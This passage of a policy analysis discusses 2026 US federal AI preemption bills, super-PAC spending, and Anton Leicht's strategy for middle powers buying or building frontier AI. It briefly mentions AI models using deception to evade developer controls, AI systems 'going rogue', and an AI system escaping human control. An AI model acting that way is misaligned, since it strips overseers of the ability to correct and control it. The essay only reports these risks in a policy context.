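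This goes well beyond Ball's 2025 draft, and the regular audits come close to the light regulation of whole companies that Leicht wanted. The Great American AI Act is broader than his deal, since it also covers topics such as AI education and 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor.

Some of the draft's safety rules have gaps. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not count a model using deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, although loss of control is one of the advocates' main fears. Bullock adds that the draft protects whistleblowers only when they report a breach of federal law, and that a developer might not have to act on an auditor's criticism. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix both problems he raises.

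In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. General laws and laws on what happens after a model is deployed would still apply.

Leicht judged that the draft would be good for AI safety, but left open whether it was worth the preemption. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Bullock credits Leicht with the point that the federal government needs to build its capacity to regulate AI now, because it cannot do so in a few days once a crisis arrives. State laws are a poor substitute, and Illinois is an example. Its new AI safety law also requires audits, but AI companies pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete over who causes their clients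 the least trouble. Under the federal draft, CAISI could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. This assumes that CAISI and the Commerce Department would do the job properly, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

Bullock objects to the range of state laws the draft could override. He believes courts would judge a state law by what it does in practice, however the legislature words it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which states could not do. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law might be overridden if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override Texas's ban on developing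 AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override many states' child-safety laws for chatbots.

Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". A handful of companies train frontier models, while a vast number of people build applications on them, and most state laws regulate the applications. Texas's law bars its attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Idaho's chatbot law puts its duties on whoever offers the service, who can comply with filters, account settings and parental controls. The reply accepts that the draft would probably reach a few laws beyond the frontier safety statutes, such as the parts of a California law that require developers to document their training data.

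The reply is convincing about Idaho, and it makes the overlap with child-safety law look smaller than Bullock suggests. But he cares more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and harder to deny. Stronger state rules for frontier developers would regulate model development under any interpretation, so the narrow one gives the advocates much less protection than it gives their allies.

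Bullock thinks most safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly preempted only state frontier safety laws. Many opposed it as written. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", ArcaMax reported, while the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected the preemption. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Leicht had advised negotiators to leave current harms out of the deal, but Bullock thinks it makes no political sense to threaten child-safety laws with a bill that contains no child-safety rules. The reaction to the draft suggests that Bullock is right.

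On July 23 Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. It keeps the audits and incident reports, and its sponsors say its uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Because the bill is limited to frontier developers, fewer groups have a reason to fight it. If its final text overrides state law only on the subjects it regulates, it will be closer to Hashim's 2025 counter-offer than to Leicht's deal.

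### Did the money work?

Leicht had feared that Leading the Future could scare congressional offices away from safety organisations without spending much of its money. By April 2026 the super-PAC and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By October it was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. It and its affiliated PACs had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. These sums total far less than $140 million, so much of the announced money must have gone elsewhere in the network or never arrived. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash among OpenAI's staff, and Transformer's own reporting had apparently contributed to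 that backlash.

The super-PAC Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Leicht was right to doubt that choice of target, since *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Bores gained support after the attacks began. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that the super-PAC had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear (*Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). However, Calvin works for an opponent of the super-PAC, and Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry gained little from the seat. Still, nervous legislators may mainly notice that the sponsor of an AI safety law faced millions of dollars in hostile advertising and lost.

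Safety donors spent more as the election approached. In October a new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super-PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime AI safety advocate running for Congress. Leading the Future, meanwhile, spent $200,000 on a Republican who had cosponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act".

Leading the Future's money did not shut safety advocates out of Congress. Obernolte and Trahan negotiated a bill built around frontier safety during the months when the super PAC looked richest. Hashim, who had called the threat overblown, was closer to the truth than Leicht was in October 2025, although Leicht had given more weight to counter-spending by November. The super PAC may still have discouraged some offices privately, since phone calls don't appear in campaign filings. The midterms offer little help in measuring this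 effect. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### Did other causes crowd out frontier safety?

Voters did turn their attention to AI, but much of it went to data centres, which Leicht's October essay had barely considered. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that 70 percent of voters in a Fox News poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and that candidates of both parties took up the idea of a pause in building them. Child safety also remained a strong cause, and in October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors.

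But frontier safety also gained attention during this period. Mythos put it on the agenda of officials who had ignored it, and Hashim and Irwin attribute part of the later public demand for regulation to a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate nominee Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

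Leicht's forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about attention. His argument was about voters, and gave little weight to the possibility that a new model's abilities would alarm the government directly. The change does fit his view that persuading officials matters more than mobilising the public. Events after Mythos also support his warning about imprecise policy. In June the administration used export controls, which Congress had never designed for AI, to force one of Anthropic's models off the market.

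His prediction that negotiators would cut frontier safety clauses to win the last few votes is still untested. No frontier safety bill has reached that stage in Congress, so negotiators have not had to choose between the audits and a child-safety clause.

### Did waiting pay?

On paper, the federal offer did improve. In autumn 2025, even Ball's draft would have required little more than transparency from developers. By June 2026, a Republican who had backed the moratorium was proposing compulsory audits and more funding for CAISI in exchange for a three-year bar on one kind of state law. Meanwhile, advocates kept their existing state laws and added the RAISE Act in New York and the audit law in Illinois. Transformer's December 2025 prediction has held up well.

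Patience only partly explains this outcome. Trahan joined because of Mythos, and an advocate turning down a deal in October 2025 could not have known that such a model would appear six months later. Many safety advocates would answer that they waited because they expected AI to become alarming quite soon. Leicht had also warned that delay alone would not put safety rules into federal law, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither preemption nor a frontier safety standard.

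Leicht has changed his view of the timing since he urged advocates not to wait for the midterms. By summer 2026, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he expected a fairly quiet election on AI, after which members of both parties would enter 2027 feeling that they "absolutely have to do something". AI drew more attention in the campaign than he expected, at least on data centres, though Axios found the Democrats' likely presidential candidates still avoiding Sanders's call for a pause.

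The November elections went well for Democrats. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in January 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have more say over the terms, and they may want child-safety rules in the same bill. Leading the Future may return, and Hashim and Irwin expect its donors to regroup around a more partisan plan for 2028.

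## His advice on countries without leading AI companies

Since January 2025 Leicht has also written about what he calls middle powers, meaning most advanced economies other than the United States and China. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said that countries without their own frontier models are heading for a future in which they face the risks of AI without capturing its benefits. If American AI agents took over much of Germany's office work, the US government could tax the companies that sell the agents, while Germany would lose much of the income tax its workers used to pay. German firms and hospitals would also depend on foreign companies, and on the US government, for AI.

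In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, from January 2025, Leicht advised these countries not to build their own models, because they were too far behind in energy, computing power and talent. He advised them to specialise instead in bottlenecks, the sectors needed to turn AI progress into real-world effects. If AI makes it cheap to design a vaccine, for example, companies that can manufacture it become more valuable. A country that is good at such work has something to sell, and AI companies have a reason to keep supplying it. Leicht also thought specialising in bottlenecks would help with security. He expected AI mainly to multiply the industrial and military strength a country already had, so the United States would gain more from an ally with many factories.

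One of his obvious examples is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. But guywj, in the Substack post *The Future's Not Set*, points out that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls. ASML attracted more American pressure, because the United States could threaten its allies over security, finance and trade. If Europe's strongest bottleneck achieved so little, weaker ones look unpromising, at least for a country acting alone. By June 2026, Leicht himself was writing that chokepoints are normally "only of limited use".

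Most countries have no company like ASML, but many have factories. Leicht described to 80,000 Hours a robot factory connected to an American model. The model suggests a change to a component, workers adjust the production line, sensors send back the results, and the model tries again. He wants governments to screen foreign purchases of such plants now, while their owners may not realise what they will be worth.

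The economist Cristina Caffarra attacked a later version of this idea, Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine*. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she called integrating European industry with American AI labs "a recipe for further capture". Leicht shares part of this worry, and told 80,000 Hours that the United States could cut a partner off with much less harm to itself than the partner could threaten in return. His plan depends on the partner's factories being about as hard to replace as the AI models, which is a guess about the future economy.

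### Why he expects treaties only after a crisis

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, from March 2025, Leicht argued that countries were almost certain not to reach the agreement many safety advocates hoped for, on international rules before the most dangerous AI systems arrived. No such treaty would work without the United States, which has little to gain from negotiating because it can regulate its own companies. Checking compliance would also mean showing foreigners closely guarded technical secrets.

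Governments also disagreed about how much AI mattered. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, it put EU members in different tiers. Leicht saw little of the bargaining he would have expected if those governments had understood the stakes. Their views were likely to change faster than diplomats could negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets, but once voters and leaders started paying attention to AI, senior politicians reopened earlier compromises and the law almost failed.

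He therefore expected narrow agreements in response to particular shocks, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. His best example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country and won Russian and Chinese support but did not last. He wanted experts to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt piece by piece at a crisis meeting. A year later, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also presented a crisis as a possible route to global coordination.

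This approach is least reassuring about loss of control, because governments can meet after a cyberattack but may not get a second chance if an AI system escapes human control. This risk doesn't improve the poor odds of an early treaty, but it explains why some advocates keep working on one.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht also objected that a treaty to slow frontier AI would hurt the United States more than China if it limited both equally, because frontier models are the main American advantage. China could use the time to improve its chip industry and spread existing AI through its economy. A fair treaty, he said, would have to slow those efforts too, and inspectors would have to check them. He also doubted that a coalition strong enough to win a pause at home would stay together for the treaty, since people worried about jobs or the environment might leave once they had the pause.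 He was more sympathetic to banning closed loops in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, because governments would struggle to see what was happening inside them.

### "How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong"

By January 2026 he was telling safety advocates to stop trying to influence American AI development through middle powers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), he listed their attempts to pass safety rules in the EU and Britain, to have allied governments lobby Washington, and to recruit signatories for a treaty. He argued that such efforts work best while mid-level officials handle them and few politicians are watching. Now a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to intervene. He considered the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI a very effective way to implement the AI Act, but he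 doubted that Europe would enforce it under pressure. He was also unsure how much its transparency rules added to California's SB 53.

Leicht thought these efforts also did damage. American safety advocates were already accused of importing European regulation, and public talk of constraining the United States from abroad made the accusation more believable. In the middle powers, advocates were asking governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. Some advocates had been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because Europe might become another competitor in the AI race. He thought this reduced their influence on subjects where governments needed their expertise.

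Leicht wanted safety advocates to help these countries cope with AI they could not control. A European government can't stop an American company from developing a dangerous model, but it can fund defences against cyberattacks or pathogens that the model might help create. Rearmament in Europe and parts of Asia is an opportunity for such projects. He also wanted advocates to work on economic strategy, partly because countries that lose badly from AI could destabilise the rest of the world. Some might go to war during a temporary technological advantage, and some might use their place in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development. He asked donors to fund new organisations, and he asked training programmes to make room for researchers who want to help their home countries.

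This advice resembles what he told American advocates about Congress. In both cases he wants advocates to start from interests politicians already have, and he warns that they will lose credibility if they campaign for too much. He does not present the middle-power strategy as a remedy for the preemption fight, which the January essay never mentions. The essay's main connection to that fight is the reputation of safety advocates in Washington.

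A Canadian reader posted about the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*. The reader wrote that winning a competitive job at an American organisation had previously seemed the only way to contribute to AI safety. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, agreed with much of the essay but thought it assumed a country with working institutions, whereas Nigeria first has to get into the discussions before others set the rules. Oladimeji also rejected the choice between national and global work, arguing that a Nigerian official who understands how oversight of AI can fail is better able to protect Nigerians and has more to contribute at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. This is a good reply where the same training serves both purposes, but it is less helpful in the case that most concerned Leicht,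 when an advocate has to ask a government to give something up for other countries' benefit.

A plan that the research group Forethought published in May 2026 challenges Leicht's advice more directly. It recommends his work on access to frontier AI, and also calls for middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. As a back-up, they would use that leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This would mean influencing how American companies build their systems, which Leicht considers unrealistic. His complaint about sacrificing national interests doesn't apply, because a country has an obvious interest in not being disempowered. He also accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" over AI development, although he thinks using it to stop development would ruin them. A narrower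 demand might do them less harm, but Washington would still have to accept it.

Later in 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on these countries. Leicht had asked for this kind of funding, but the projects it invites include using leverage to make AI safer and helping the great powers coordinate, which are aims he had told advocates to drop.

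### From importing AI to a $500 billion project

In February 2026 Leicht still thought middle powers could not build frontier AI and should buy it. *Import Imperatives* (2026) describes three ways a foreign supplier could hurt them: raising prices, rationing supply as oil exporters do, or cutting them off altogether. Being able to switch suppliers helps with prices, and buying from data centres in several countries helps with rationing. No affordable policy fully removes the danger of a cutoff, but countries could run their most sensitive systems on their own secure equipment and, as a fallback, keep a "fast follower" such as France's Mistral, a company that stays some months behind the leaders.

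A week later, Leicht published *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) with Dean Ball, whose draft preemption bill had come shortly before Leicht's proposed deal. They argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

By May he was more worried about access. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model only to selected US companies, and OpenAI had limited the release of a similar model. In *Cut Off* (2026), Leicht expected such restrictions to spread because of security fears, a shortage of computing power, and an administration that uses whatever it controls as a bargaining chip. He wanted countries to offer American companies good terms for building data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to their best models. If the US government then tried to restrict that access, companies with billions invested abroad would have a reason to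 lobby against it. He remained confident that middle powers could not solve the problem by building frontier systems themselves, but said they would need to keep "some ability to build" in case everything else failed.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, and Americans lost access too. Both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

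Within days of the shutdown, Leicht published *The Moonshot* (2026). He believed the administration had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had barely considered its allies. He reasoned that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and the United States is too volatile to rely on, a country that wants certainty needs its own frontier model. He had doubted both conditions, but the evidence for them was growing, and he thought sceptics like himself had dismissed the idea "too readily".

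He roughly estimated that such a project would cost $500 billion over four years. About $275 billion to $300 billion would buy some three million advanced chips and house them in data centres. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to affected regions and other measures to keep voters from turning against the project. The EU, Canada and Australia would probably have to start without Britain, Japan and South Korea, which still hoped for good bilateral deals with Washington. If the United States blocked the chip sales, the coalition would threaten to withhold ASML's machines and hope that Nvidia, the American chipmaker, would lobby to keep its customers. That would use up leverage that Leicht had earlier wanted for negotiating access.

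Leicht still preferred a division of labour in which the United States builds frontier models and its allies supply what it lacks, although *The Moonshot* can easily be mistaken for a change of mind. Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Leicht thinks middle powers "should band together and build their own frontier models". But Leicht told Reed he was "not sold" on the project and did not expect it to happen, and *The Moonshot* ends by conceding that no cabinet will approve it. He said he would change his mind if the United States blocked the access deals and governments also became willing to pay. Waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's price.

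Leicht explained why he now took the project more seriously. He had expected another year to arrange access deals, but the shutdown had made export controls on AI models a realistic policy much sooner. He did not mention, however, that he had also reversed his position on fast followers. In February he had recommended one as a fallback in case of a cutoff. In June he argued that a fast follower would be no use after a cutoff, because it would have no visible frontier to copy and a second-best model would not be good enough.

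He may also have underrated what the June order meant for his import strategy. He told 80,000 Hours that the shutdown was "a red herring", because Americans had lost Fable too and allies still had equal access. Access was equal in the end, but the order was aimed at foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept the models while allies lost them, which is what his data-centre deals are supposed to prevent. For the most sensitive models, Leicht said that allies would also have to meet American security standards. This might win them exemptions, but Washington would still decide who qualifies.

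The Substack writer guywj feared that such an all-or-nothing plan would become an argument for doing nothing. guywj suggested that allies first pool the bottlenecks they control, such as ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips and Canadian energy, and bargain together for access. If that failed, the same coalition could build the model. Leicht had recommended joint negotiations in February, so the two writers agree more than the reply suggests. Both plans could fail if Washington offers one member a better deal. Leicht would discourage members from leaving his project by making them commit money they could not take back. A coalition formed only to bargain would have no such fund, so it would be cheaper to start but easier to leave.
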